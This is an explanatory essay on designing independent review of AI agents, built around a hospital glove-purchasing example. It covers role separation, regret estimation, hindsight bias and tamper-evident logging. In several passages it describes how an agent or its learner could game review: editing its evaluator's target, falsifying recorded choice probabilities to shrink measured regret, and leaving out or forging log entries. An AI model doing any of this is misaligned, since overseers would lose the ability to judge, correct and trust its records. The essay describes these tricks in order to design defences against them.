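# Independent review of an AI agent's decisions, and who checks the reviewer

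## Recorder, judge and learner: three roles in reviewing an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out. Most current agents combine a language model with a surrounding program called the harness. The model picks an action, such as querying a database or sending an order, and the harness executes it and returns the result to the model as input for its next choice. An agent can repeat this loop for hours or days without a person watching, so someone has to review its decisions afterwards and identify the mistakes. In an independent review, a party other than the agent does this. The work includes keeping a record of the decisions, judging them, and changing the agent's behaviour as a result, and a party that controls more than one of these tasks can bias the outcome.

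Suppose a hospital lets an agent buy its supplies, and two suppliers have sent quotes for gloves. Supplier A charges 8,000 dollars but sometimes delivers late, which costs the hospital another 20,000 dollars. Supplier B charges 9,500 dollars and always delivers on time. Whether ordering from A would be a mistake depends on how likely a delay is and how much the agent could have known about that likelihood when it placed the order.

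Review matters more when the agent learns from it. In reinforcement learning, a common method, a person or program gives the agent's actions a numerical score. Over thousands of rounds, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A simpler method leaves the weights alone and edits the agent's written instructions or stored notes based on past results. Either way, the procedure works from the score and has no access to what the people who set it up intended. If the purchasing agent scores well whenever an order comes in under budget, training will push it toward supplier A, even in a month when A's drivers are on strike.

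The hospital could have a reviewer approve or block each order before it goes to the supplier. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal managers, gives priority to preventive controls of this kind. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes that no autonomous act should proceed without explicit authorisation, though his model is conceptual and not supported by measurements. The weakness of checking first is that the reviewer has to decide quickly and rely on a forecast, because nobody knows yet whether A will be late.

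Review after the action comes too late to change that order, but the reviewer has more time and knows the delivery date and the final bill. A wrong verdict before the action spoils one purchase, while a wrong verdict afterwards can alter every later purchase of the same sort once the agent has trained on it.

After-the-fact review needs three roles. The recorder writes down what the agent saw, could have done, did and caused. For the gloves, that means both quotations, anything the agent had read about A's punctuality, the order itself and the date the boxes arrived. The judge, which can be a person, a model, a program or a panel, rules on the quality of the recorded decision. The ruling and its reasons are the verdict. The learner changes the agent's future behaviour in response to verdicts. It is often a training procedure that the developer runs, and so is formally separate from the agent.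 But when the learner succeeds, the agent gets better verdicts, so for questions of bias the learner counts as part of the party under review.

A regret tribunal is a judge or panel, separate from the agent, that rules after the fact on whether a decision should be regretted and so learned from. In its technical sense, regret is roughly how much better the best available alternative was than the action taken. There is no settled literature under the name "regret tribunal", but the parts are familiar from law, accounting, computer security and machine learning.

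### Why the roles belong in different hands

The legal root is the maxim that no one should judge their own case, which a Roman imperial decree laid down as early as 376. James Madison, defending the draft US constitution in *Federalist 10* (1787), argued that a man should not judge his own case because his "interest would certainly bias his judgment" and might well corrupt his integrity. Madison thought the rule applied even more strongly to a group of men who are both judges and parties. Replacing a biased judge with a panel therefore doesn't fix the problem if the panel's members all share the same stake.

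English courts came to require no proof of bias when applying the rule that nobody may judge their own case. In 1852 the House of Lords held that Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, could not sit in a canal company's case because he owned shares in the company, although nobody suggested that the shares had swayed him. It is easier to check a judge's position than to find out what influenced the judge's thinking, especially when the judge is a neural network.

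The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule called the maxim "an exaggerated and misleading half-truth" in 2012. Impartiality does have a drawback, because a separate judge has only what the record preserved, while the agent had the whole context of the glove order.

A rule about human self-interest can also apply to software, even if the software has no greed or pride, because training can create a similar problem. If verdicts determine which behaviour survives training, any behaviour that improves the verdicts tends to survive, even if it does so by spoiling the evidence and nobody planned it.

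Accountants arrived at much the same arrangement to prevent theft. The person who authorises a payment neither holds the money nor keeps the books. Someone who did all three could pay a firm that does not exist and then record the payment as an ordinary one. When three people share the duties, a thief needs an accomplice. GAO includes this segregation of duties among the control activities in its federal standard. The bookkeeper corresponds closely to the recorder. The learner has no real counterpart in a finance office, since an audit does not immediately change a clerk's habits.

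David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, carried the practice into computer security in 1987. Military security policy at the time dealt mainly with who may read a secret. Clark and Wilson argued that a business worries more about who may alter its data, and their integrity model works as follows:

- Nobody edits important data directly. Users change them only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data.
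- Someone must certify that this list keeps conflicting duties apart, and a person who certifies a program may not run it.
- Every approved program writes to an append-only log, a record that accepts new entries but lets nobody alter or remove old ones undetected. The entries must be full enough for a reader to reconstruct what happened.

Their example was a purchase in which different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the arrival of the invoice and authorise the payment, so that the books match the storeroom unless some of these people conspire. The paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* sets out the workshop's results.

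Separation of duty is broader than Clark and Wilson's model. Nash and Poland described a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions that separates duties sensibly but fails that model's rules. They also gave an example of dynamic separation of duty, in which what a person may do next depends on what has already happened in the case. A dynamic rule would let one AI model judge orders on some days and place them on others, as long as it never judged an order it had placed. It is harder to say whether a second copy of the same AI model counts as a separate party.

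### What each merger makes possible

Suppose that the agent ordered from A and the gloves came late.

A party that is both recorder and learner benefits from favorable verdicts and also chooses the evidence they rest on. It might leave out a warning about A's deliveries that the agent had read, or leave out B's quotation, so that the order from A looks like the only one possible. An honest and competent judge can then acquit the agent because the record is incomplete. This can happen without anyone lying. A developer who tries several logging formats and keeps the one under which the agent scores best may have selected the format that drops entries that count against it. Training then compounds the error, since each undeserved acquittal makes the same kind of order more likely.

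If the judge is also the learner, the standard can change even when the record is flawless. The learner's job is to reduce the number of regretted orders. It can do this by making the agent a better buyer, which is hard, or by counting a late delivery as a mistake only if the hospital had to cancel an operation. The second method lowers the number, but the gloves arrive as late as before. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe this danger for agents that improve software. An agent that can change its evaluator can raise its score by changing the target. Their system relies on machine-checked proofs about its code. A change that breaks a proved statement fails to build, but a change that edits the statement itself goes through. They conclude that someone other than the optimiser must hold the evaluation criteria.

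A combined recorder and judge gains nothing from the agent's score, but its errors can go undetected. Suppose it rules that the agent could not have known about A's delays, when a warning was in the agent's inbox all along. A separate record would still contain the warning, and the hospital could point to it and ask for a new ruling. But a judge that also keeps the record can write down only the facts it relied on. The missed warning would not be among them, so the record would support the ruling and the hospital would have no grounds to contest it. Nor could anyone later work out how often the judge errs, because that would require the facts it left out.

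Keeping the roles apart protects against a single accident or betrayal. The computer scientist Roger Needham saw the same benefit in 1973 in a lock that needs two keys. Separation does not make whoever fills the roles honest or competent, and most of the protection disappears if the parties collude or make the same mistakes.

### Two designs from 2026

Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon built L3M, a harness that keeps an agent's permissions outside the agent's control. Only the harness writes the agent's log, which is append-only. By default, a second model reviews any action that the harness can neither undo nor confine in advance. This reviewer has no tools. It reads the proposed action and the agent's stated reason, then rules the action safe or unsafe. If the ruling is unsafe, the agent can drop the action, find another way to do the work, or defend the action. If the two still disagree,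 the question goes to a human. Separately, another agent can use the logs to draft improvements to the agent's standing instructions, and a human decides whether to publish them. The infrastructure for this learning step exists, but Eisenach and colleagues report no measured gain from it.

L3M divides the work much as a regret tribunal does, but it isn't one, because it reviews before the action. The weakness in this division is that the reviewer depends on the agent's own account of why it wants to act, as well as on the log the harness keeps. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that such an account can omit things the reviewer needed. For example, the agent could truthfully give "cheapest quotation" as its reason for ordering from A and leave out the delays.

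They tested the system on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, with three attempts at each. Reviewing the agent's shell commands added roughly 85 per cent more model calls and 50 per cent more tokens (the units of text a model processes). No human was present to settle unresolved disputes, so the system gave a preset answer. The success rate was 41.7 per cent without review and 40.5 or 43.2 per cent with it, depending on whether that answer was yes or no. With so few tasks, those differences are not meaningful. The reviewer's first verdict was "safe" about two thirds of the time. When it was not, about nine in ten second rounds ended in "safe" after the agent defended itself. The first objections may have been mostly mistaken, or the agent may have been good at persuading the reviewer. The trial gives no rate at which the reviewer caught harmful commands,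 so we can't tell which explanation is right.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) is closer to a proposal. It addresses agents that belong to different owners and do business with one another over the internet. The agents write the rules for their joint work as smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain. Ordinary software does the work under those rules, humans adjudicate, and the owner of an offending agent bears the penalty. Before anyone evaluates a piece of work, the agent must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of the work's record, so that later changes to the record can be detected. The human panel that rules on disputes receives this record but does not run the logging, which keeps recorder and judge separate. Agents also cannot control how quickly their reputation scores fade, so they do not set the standard either.

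Ruan and Zhang call all their claims hypotheses. When they published, they had run only pilots with five agents and mock contracts, and their main experiments were still in progress. The full experiments replace the human adjudicators with a fixed decision rule, which will make adjudication look more consistent than it would be with people. The design also assumes that a set of official "clerk" agents can be trusted, including one that inspects the process and prepares briefings on the evidence. Ruan and Zhang concede that the design would have no defence left if the adjudicators were compromised while most of the agents were hostile.

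## What it means for a decision to be regretted

Regret is the loss from an agent's action minus the loss from the best alternative. A judge can measure it in foresight, using the losses expected from the information available when the agent acted, or in hindsight, using the action's actual loss and the loss the best alternative would have led to as events unfolded.

In the glove case, suppose that, based on its past deliveries, supplier A has a 10 per cent risk of delivering late, which would cost the hospital 20,000 dollars. A charges 8,000 dollars, so ordering from it has an expected cost of 8,000 + 0.1 × 20,000 = 10,000 dollars, compared with 9,500 for the punctual supplier B. Choosing A is a mistake that adds 500 dollars to the expected cost, even if the gloves arrive on time. If the risk were 5 per cent, A's expected cost would be 9,000 dollars, and choosing A would be right even if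 the gloves arrived late. The two suppliers have the same expected cost when the risk is 7.5 per cent.

In hindsight, the regret depends on whether A delivered on time. If it did, an order from A carries no regret and an order from B carries 1,500 dollars. If A was late, an order from A carries 18,500 dollars of regret and an order from B carries none. So if the risk of A being late is 10 per cent, about nine in ten orders would carry regret for an agent that sensibly bought from B every time.

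Over many orders, the two measures give the same ranking of the suppliers. At a 10 per cent risk, hindsight regret averages 1,850 dollars for A and 1,350 for B, a difference of 500 dollars, which is the same as under the other measure. On a single order, though, hindsight regret depends mostly on luck.

Many tasks involve a series of decisions, so a judge has to work out which of them went wrong. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), which tests how language models rely on imperfect partners, scores each step by its regret in foresight. This is how much higher the action's expected cost is than that of the best available action, given everything that has happened so far and assuming that the best possible decisions follow. Suppose A always warns the hospital of a delay in time for the agent to cancel and buy elsewhere for 11,000 dollars. Even at a 10 per cent risk of delay, ordering from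 A then has an expected cost of only 8,300 dollars and is the right choice. If the agent ignores the warning and the gloves come late, its mistake was failing to cancel, which cost 17,000 dollars.

### Regret over a whole series

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how algorithms improve with experience, often uses cumulative regret. This is the total reward the agent would have received by always repeating the single action that turned out best overall, minus the total it actually received. If outcomes are measured as losses instead of rewards, the subtraction is reversed.

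Suppose the agent orders from A 100 times and ten deliveries are late. The total bill is 1,000,000 dollars. Buying from B every time would have cost 950,000, so the cumulative regret is 50,000 dollars. Some algorithms provably shrink their average regret per round towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the outcomes. This guarantee is useful because it holds even if nobody knows the risk of a delay.

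But a fixed action can be an easy standard to meet. An agent that always bought from B would have a cumulative regret of zero. Suppose that each of A's ten delays followed a public strike notice. An agent that read the notices could have bought from B those ten times and from A the other ninety, for 815,000 dollars. The agent that always chose B missed 135,000 dollars in savings, but its cumulative regret doesn't include them because "check for strikes first" is not a fixed action. Cumulative regret also doesn't identify which orders were mistakes. The hospital can use it to check whether the agent is doing worse than a simple rule, but a tribunal that rules on individual orders needs regret in foresight.

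### Judges who know the outcome

Counting every late delivery as a mistake would be simpler, but it would count some good decisions as mistakes. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decision-making, notes that evaluators may turn to outcomes because a list of the correct choices is often impractical to obtain, but that outcomes depend on chance as well as on the quality of the decision. An agent that treated every late delivery as a mistake might switch to B for good, paying an extra 500 dollars an order even when the risk is only 5 per cent.

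Even someone who tries to judge a decision only by what was known when it was made usually knows how it turned out, and people find such knowledge hard to set aside. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, measured this effect on students in Israel. They read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one.

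In all 24 comparisons, students who had been told an outcome gave it a higher average probability than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group of students, being told that the British had won raised the probability given to a British victory from 34 to 57 per cent. The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won rated the officers' slow lessons in caution at 5.8 on a seven-point scale of relevance, against 4.1 for students who believed that the Gurkhas had won.

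Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, 80 students answered as though they did not know the ending, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students tried to guess what uninformed students had said, and those who knew an outcome were off by an average of 8.7 points. This tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it is called hindsight bias.

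In Fischhoff's first experiment, hearing an outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it, on average. If the same happened to the judge of the glove order, a 5 per cent risk would look like 9.5 per cent once the judge knew that A had been late. That is above the break-even point, so the judge would find a mistake of about 400 dollars in an order that was right. This calculation is only an illustration, since the students were guessing about a war and had no delivery statistics to rely on. But Fischhoff found a larger effect for less likely outcomes, which suggests that rare failures need particular care.

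Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one success and two failures. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failed attempt, from 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its result in nearly the same words, so it may not be independent evidence. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on Fischhoff's paper, points to many other experiments and real-world settings where researchers have found the bias. The bias therefore looks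 real, but its size in a particular tribunal is hard to predict.

A judge can also know the exact risk and still be swayed by the result, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated this bias by telling twenty undergraduates the risks of medical decisions and asking them to rate each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

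Another of their experiments used gambles, where nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had private information. A man could take 200 dollars or an 80 per cent chance of 300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the 200 dollars, they rated that at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. This is a problem for a tribunal that calculates regret in hindsight, because it has to find out how the rejected option would have turned out, and knowing this can also bias its view of the decision.

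Outcome bias has held up better than Fischhoff's original experiment. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The bias also appeared among the 44 people who said outcomes should not count. Most of the others thought outcomes should count, so a hospital that appoints human judges would first have to explain to them why a good order can end badly.

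### What the judge should do with the outcome

A late delivery can still be useful evidence of what the agent knew. Baron and Hershey's raters knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, but a tribunal may not. If the record could be incomplete, a late delivery makes it more likely that the agent had seen a warning the record omits. Baron and Hershey note that outcomes matter most as evidence when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

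The outcome can also change what the agent should do next without making its earlier decision wrong. Suppose A had been late in 1 of 25 deliveries (4 per cent) and is now late again. Its rate rises to 2 in 26 (7.7 per cent), so the next order should go to B. If A had instead been late in 10 of 250 deliveries, the new delay would raise its rate only to 4.4 per cent, and A would still be the better choice. The original order was right in both cases. A judge who can only answer "mistake" or "no mistake" cannot express this, so the verdict should separate the ruling on the old order from the advice for the next one.

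A tribunal could work in two stages. The judge would first see the record as it stood when the agent placed the order, estimate the risk of a delay, and rule. The judge would learn the delivery date only after ruling, and could then reopen the case if the outcome pointed to missing evidence, but not merely because it was bad. Hiding the outcome is more promising than warning the judge about hindsight bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warnings have no discernible effect, but suggests that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might work.

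Hiding the outcome is harder if the judge is a language model and the case concerns public events, because the model may have learned about them in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asked a model, without giving it any financial documents, whether Amazon's capital spending had gone up in the third quarter of 2020. The model gave the correct answer, "up", a probability of about 97 per cent. The paper proposes measuring recall by adding the probabilities that a model gives to "up" and "down" when it could also answer "unknown". A tribunal could run a similar test before trusting a model judge with an old case. A private glove order from last month is unlikely to be in the training data, but a national drivers' strike might be.

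Language models can make errors similar to people's. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 replication by Almeida and colleagues in which models showed far larger hindsight effects than people when judging legal responsibility. Nakayashiki's own experiment tested whether a chance failure affects the lessons models write for later use. It used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools whose past success rates were on record. In the main condition, a scripted agent used the more reliable tool, and the experimenter assigned the run a success or a failure. A model wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the tools' full record and chose a tool for the next run.

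After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse one 11.6 per cent of the time if they had read the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4 per cent if they had read an irrelevant note. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, since a recent failure can signal a lasting fault. The effect was about 18 percentage points where the record left that possibility open, but it was still 4 points where the record stated that failures were independent. Six of the eleven models showed the effect clearly, and in the other five it was under 10 points.

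Better instructions reduced the problem without removing it. Adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision only on what was known before the outcome lowered the rate from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. The rate fell to 3.1 per cent with a different instruction, worded the same way for successes and failures, that let the model say nothing needed to change. The tasks were artificial and nobody ran the chosen tools, so these rates may not carry over to working agents. A tribunal's judge also needs to be able to report that there is no lesson in an unlucky delivery.

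### Estimating regret from past orders

The glove example assumed that the hospital knew the risk of a delay. In practice, it has to estimate costs from past orders, which show what the supplier the agent chose did but not what the other would have done.

If the agent chooses partly at random, the judge can correct for the missing half. The recorder notes the probability with which the agent chose its supplier on each order. To estimate the cost of always buying from B, the judge takes every order that went to B, divides its cost by the probability that the agent would choose B on that occasion, adds up the results and divides by the number of all orders:

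estimated cost of "always B" = (1/n) × sum of (cost ÷ probability of B) over the orders that went to B

Here n counts every order, including those that went to A. An order that went to B after having a one-in-five chance of doing so counts five times, because it represents itself and four similar orders that went to A. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting.

Suppose the record covers 1,000 orders. The agent chose A with probability 0.8, at an average cost of 10,000 dollars, and B with probability 0.2, at an average cost of 9,500. About 200 orders went to B, and each counts five times. The estimate for "always B" is 200 × 5 × 9,500 ÷ 1,000 = 9,500 dollars an order. The agent's own average was 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 9,500 = 9,900 dollars. The agent's estimated regret is therefore 400 dollars an order.

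A plain average of B's costs would have given the same answer here, but only because the agent chose B equally often in all circumstances. Suppose instead that B costs 9,000 dollars in quiet months, when the agent picks it 10 per cent of the time, and 10,000 dollars in busy months, when the agent picks it half the time. If the 1,000 orders are split evenly between quiet and busy months, B gets 50 orders in quiet months and 250 in busy ones. The plain average is then 9,833 dollars, which is too high because most of B's orders came in busy months. Weighting counts each quiet-month order ten times and each busy-month order twice, which gives the true figure of 9,500 dollars.

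The estimate is only as accurate as the recorded probabilities. In the simple case, if the agent records 0.1 when the true probability was 0.2, each order from B counts ten times instead of five, and "always B" seems to cost 19,000 dollars an order. The agent's 9,900 then looks excellent, even though every recorded cost is correct.

The judge can notice this without knowing the true probabilities by averaging the weights over all orders, counting each order from A as zero. If the recorded probabilities are correct, the average should be close to 1, because an order with a one-in-five chance of going to B gets a weight of five one time in five. In the falsified record the average is 2. With correct probabilities, the average over 1,000 orders would rarely fall outside about 0.87 to 1.13. The check needs a long record, because over ten orders even correct probabilities would give an average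 of 2 or more about one time in eight.

It also misses subtler errors. Suppose half of the 200 orders from B cost 9,000 dollars each and the other half cost 10,000. If the agent can fill in the probabilities after seeing the bills, it can record 0.5 for the cheap orders and 0.125 for the expensive ones. The weights are 2 and 8, and their average over all the orders is exactly 1. But the estimate for "always B" rises to 9,800 dollars, and the agent's regret falls from 400 dollars an order to 100. To prevent this, the recorder has to fix each probability before anyone knows the cost.

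Estimates for rarely chosen options can be unreliable even when the record is accurate. If the agent chose B only 1 per cent of the time, about ten orders in 1,000 would go to B, and each would count 100 times in the estimate. If one of those orders had an unusual extra cost of $20,000, the estimate for "always B" would rise by $2,000 an order. The judge should therefore report a margin of error and not find a mistake when the estimated regret is smaller than that margin.

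### When regret cannot be computed

If the agent never tried B, the record contains no deliveries from B, and the judge would have to divide by a probability of zero. B's quotation is on file, but it doesn't show whether B delivers on time. Unless the judge finds outside evidence, such as another hospital's delivery records, the correct verdict is "not computable".

That verdict means the record doesn't show whether A was the better choice, and the hospital has to decide whether finding out is worth paying for. The verdict must not count as an acquittal, because an agent could then avoid any finding of regret by always using the same supplier, and nobody would ever find out what the alternatives cost. Nor should it count as a mistake, since A may well have been the better choice.

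The hospital can find out how B performs by sending it a small share of orders at random. At 2 per cent, B would receive about 20 of every 1,000 orders. If A is the better choice because its risk of delay is 5 per cent, those 20 orders would cost an extra 10,000 dollars, or 10 dollars for each of the 1,000. The hospital should make the random selection itself so that it knows the probabilities without relying on the agent to report them. This is cheap for gloves, but random trials may be unacceptable where a bad choice could kill a patient, and some decisions will remain impossible to judge in this way.

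### Alternatives, waiting and the price of a loss

Regret depends on which alternatives the judge considers. A mistake can go unnoticed if a quotation is missing, but a longer list can also distort the result. To compare decisions with different stakes, *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* divides regret by the gap between the best and worst options. If the list contains only A and B and the risk of delay is 10 per cent, an order from A scores 1, the worst possible. Adding a supplier that charges 12,000 dollars lowers the score to 0.2, but the hospital still loses 500 dollars, so a tribunal should report the loss in dollars as well.

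Judges are tempted to add alternatives after a bad outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that one can always argue that the decision-maker should have considered other options or gathered more information, but that this argument comes to mind more readily after a failure. The fairest remedy is to settle the list of alternatives before the judge learns the outcome and to apply the same rule to orders that went well.

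Gathering information belongs on the list if the agent could have done it. Suppose a free telephone call to A would have revealed for certain whether the delivery would be late. At a 10 per cent risk, an agent that called first would buy from A nine times out of ten and from B otherwise, at an expected cost of 8,150 dollars. Ordering without calling would then be a mistake, with an expected extra cost of 1,350 dollars for B and 1,850 dollars for A. These figures equal the average regret in hindsight, so judging the agent in hindsight means comparing it with someone who could have made that call, which is fair only when such a call was possible.

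Waiting is also a decision. If news of a strike would arrive tomorrow and a day's delay costs the hospital 200 dollars, waiting has an expected cost of 8,350 dollars, which is less than that of ordering from either supplier today. If the last box of gloves is nearly empty, waiting could be the worst choice. But an agent that does nothing leaves no order for a tribunal to review. The hospital can solve this by having the recorder note at regular times what the agent could have done, including when it did nothing. *The architecture of regret* (2026), a project note that calls regret "an accounting interface", proposes recording waits along with failed and blocked actions, but reports no measured results.

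The size of a loss also depends on whose values the judge uses. The 20,000 dollars for a late delivery might cover emergency purchases and overtime, while a surgeon who has to postpone operations might put the loss at 40,000. At a 5 per cent risk, A is the better choice by 500 dollars under the first figure and the worse choice by 500 dollars under the second. More data on deliveries cannot settle this disagreement. The agent and its developer should not settle it either, because a lower figure for delays would make the agent's decisions look better.

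People's regrets can help show what they value when their choices alone are ambiguous. A purchasing manager who keeps ordering from supplier A may not mind delays, or may mind them a great deal but underestimate the risk. If the manager regrets the order after a late delivery, the second explanation becomes more likely. But this inference assumes that regret reflects what people value, which their choices cannot prove. People sometimes express regret out of politeness or to protect their jobs, so it helps to ask them which kinds of regret they consider sincere.

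Human regret also depends on outcomes, so a manager may regret a sound order only because it turned out badly. Regret is therefore better evidence of how much a late delivery matters than of whether the order was a mistake. A hospital could use regret to decide how much weight to give a delay, fix that weight before the next order, and leave the judge to work out whether the risk was worth taking.

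## The recorder: signed records and what they prove

A judge who rules on the glove order without hindsight depends on the recorder to show what the agent knew at the time. Cryptography makes later edits to the record easy to detect and takes very little computation. It helps much less when an entry was false from the start or was never written.

### What a decision record contains

Every entry needs the time the recorder wrote it, so the judge can separate what the agent knew from what came later.

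| What to record | In the glove order | When to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent saw | Both quotations, A's past deliveries, any strike notice the agent opened | As it arrives |
| The options | Order from A, order from B, telephone A first, wait a day | Before the choice |
| The choice and its probability | A, with probability 0.8 | Before the order goes out |
| The stated reason and forecast | "A is cheaper even allowing for delays"; 5 per cent risk of delay | Before the order goes out |
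| The outcome | Delivery date and final bill | When the gloves and the bill arrive |

The probability should come from whoever makes the random draw, not from the agent's own report. The record should also identify the version of the model and its instructions, because the learner may change them between orders.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) offers a way to decide what else belongs in the file. It starts from English administrative law, in which courts generally ask whether a public body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right result. It divides automated decision-making into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and breaks these into twelve steps that each need records. For the hospital, the commissioning records would show who set the cost of a late delivery at 20,000 dollars, and why. The investigation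 records would show who has opened the file since.

Records of use have to cover what actually happened, because daily practice often differs from written procedure. If the hospital's manual requires the agent to check for strikes before ordering, the judge needs a record of the search itself, with its date and results.

Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything. A reviewer who receives every page the agent opened in a month may miss the one strike notice. They want records to be relevant to whoever will review them, accurate (which includes being complete), proportionate and comprehensible. They let each organisation choose the exact fields, and do not test their framework on a working system.

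### From a hash to a tree

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of a price in the file gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two files that share a hash. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed sending only a document's hash to a time-stamping service, which could certify the document's date without reading or storing it.

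A digital signature links a record to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. A program computes the signature from the private key and the record's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. Forging a signature without the private key is impractical.

Separate signatures would not stop someone from deleting a whole record. A hash chain helps with this by including the previous link in each new one:

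new link = hash of (previous link + new entry)

Changing or removing the first order therefore changes every later link. Haber and Stornetta linked their certificates in a similar way, so the service could not insert a back-dated document among certificates it had already issued. The service could still fabricate a whole chain, long enough to exhaust anyone who checked it. To rule that out, someone outside the service has to hold a link from the real chain.

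Chains are slow to check because the reader needs every entry from the disputed one to the latest. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) solves this with a hash tree. Suppose the log contains eight orders. The recorder hashes each order, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, those four in pairs to get two, and those two together to get one, called the root. The recorder signs the root, which depends on all eight orders.

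To prove that order 3 is in the log, the recorder provides the order and three hashes: the hash of order 4, the combined hash of orders 1 and 2, and the combined hash of orders 5 to 8. The reader hashes order 3 and combines the result with each of these hashes in turn. If the final result equals the signed root, order 3 is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with the common 32-byte hashes.

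A reader can also check that the log has only grown. Suppose it had six orders yesterday and has eight today. The recorder provides three combined hashes, one for orders 1 to 4, one for orders 5 and 6, and one for orders 7 and 8. The first two together should give yesterday's root, and all three should give today's. If someone had altered order 2 overnight, no single set of hashes would produce both roots. Certificate Transparency, a public system that logs the certificates browsers use to identify websites, uses both kinds of proof.

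Crosby and Wallach tested their tree on a log of 80 million events. A proof that one event was present took about 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. Their program handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, far more than a purchasing agent would generate. But the log is tamper-evident only if someone asks for these proofs.

### What a valid signature leaves open

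If the recorder's signature on the glove order is valid, the hospital knows that someone with the recorder's key signed this exact text. It also knows where the order comes in the sequence of records if the order is in a chain or tree whose root an outsider holds.

Signing a record does not make its text true. Crosby and Wallach accept that whoever submits entries could submit garbage. If the recorder writes that the agent saw no strike notice, the signature preserves that sentence whether or not a notice was in the inbox.

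A signature also doesn't identify who controlled the key. If the agent runs on the machine that stores the key, it may be able to sign entries in the recorder's name, so the key should be kept on a machine the agent can't reach. Someone who steals the key can back-date the entries they sign. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, suggests relying on when a separate log received an entry and rejecting everything that arrives after the owner has reported the key stolen. Entries forged between the theft and the report would still pass.

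According to Haber and Stornetta, a time-stamp normally shows only that a document existed by a certain time, since its author may have written it much earlier. Stornetta and colleagues (1992) explain that to show a document was written after some event, the author has to include something nobody could have predicted beforehand. For example, if a warehouse clerk must enter a code that the driver reveals on arrival, the clerk can't fill in the delivery record the day before.

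Approvals need the same care. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation for one email, but the server that issues permissions had no grant for it, so the only evidence of approval came from the agent's side. At the hospital, the manager's approval should name the supplier, the quantity and the price, and should go to a system the agent does not run.

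### Missing entries and the second writer

A record can pass every cryptographic check even if it leaves something out. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding harness a hash chain over its own record and then made it write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness made these changes before it computed the hashes.

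Omissions also happen without sabotage. When the model sent several commands at once, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of tests, 19 of its 28 runs had gaps caused by this or one other kind of refusal. Dai and colleagues also inspected sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. L3M stops its agent from writing to the log, but an outsider can't tell from that whether the harness recorded everything.

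Zhao proves that better signatures cannot fix this. Suppose the hospital claims that its agent obtained a quotation from B before every order. The claim may be true, or the agent may have placed one extra order without asking B and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so a judge who reads only the log can't correctly find the claim supported. The proof assumes that the agent and its operators may omit actions but never invent them. Letting them invent entries too would only make the log less reliable.

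Disproving the claim is easier, because one order without a quotation is enough, as long as the judge can be sure that the order is real and the file of quotations is complete. If the records neither prove nor disprove the claim, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", much like the "not computable" that a tribunal should return when it lacks data on B.

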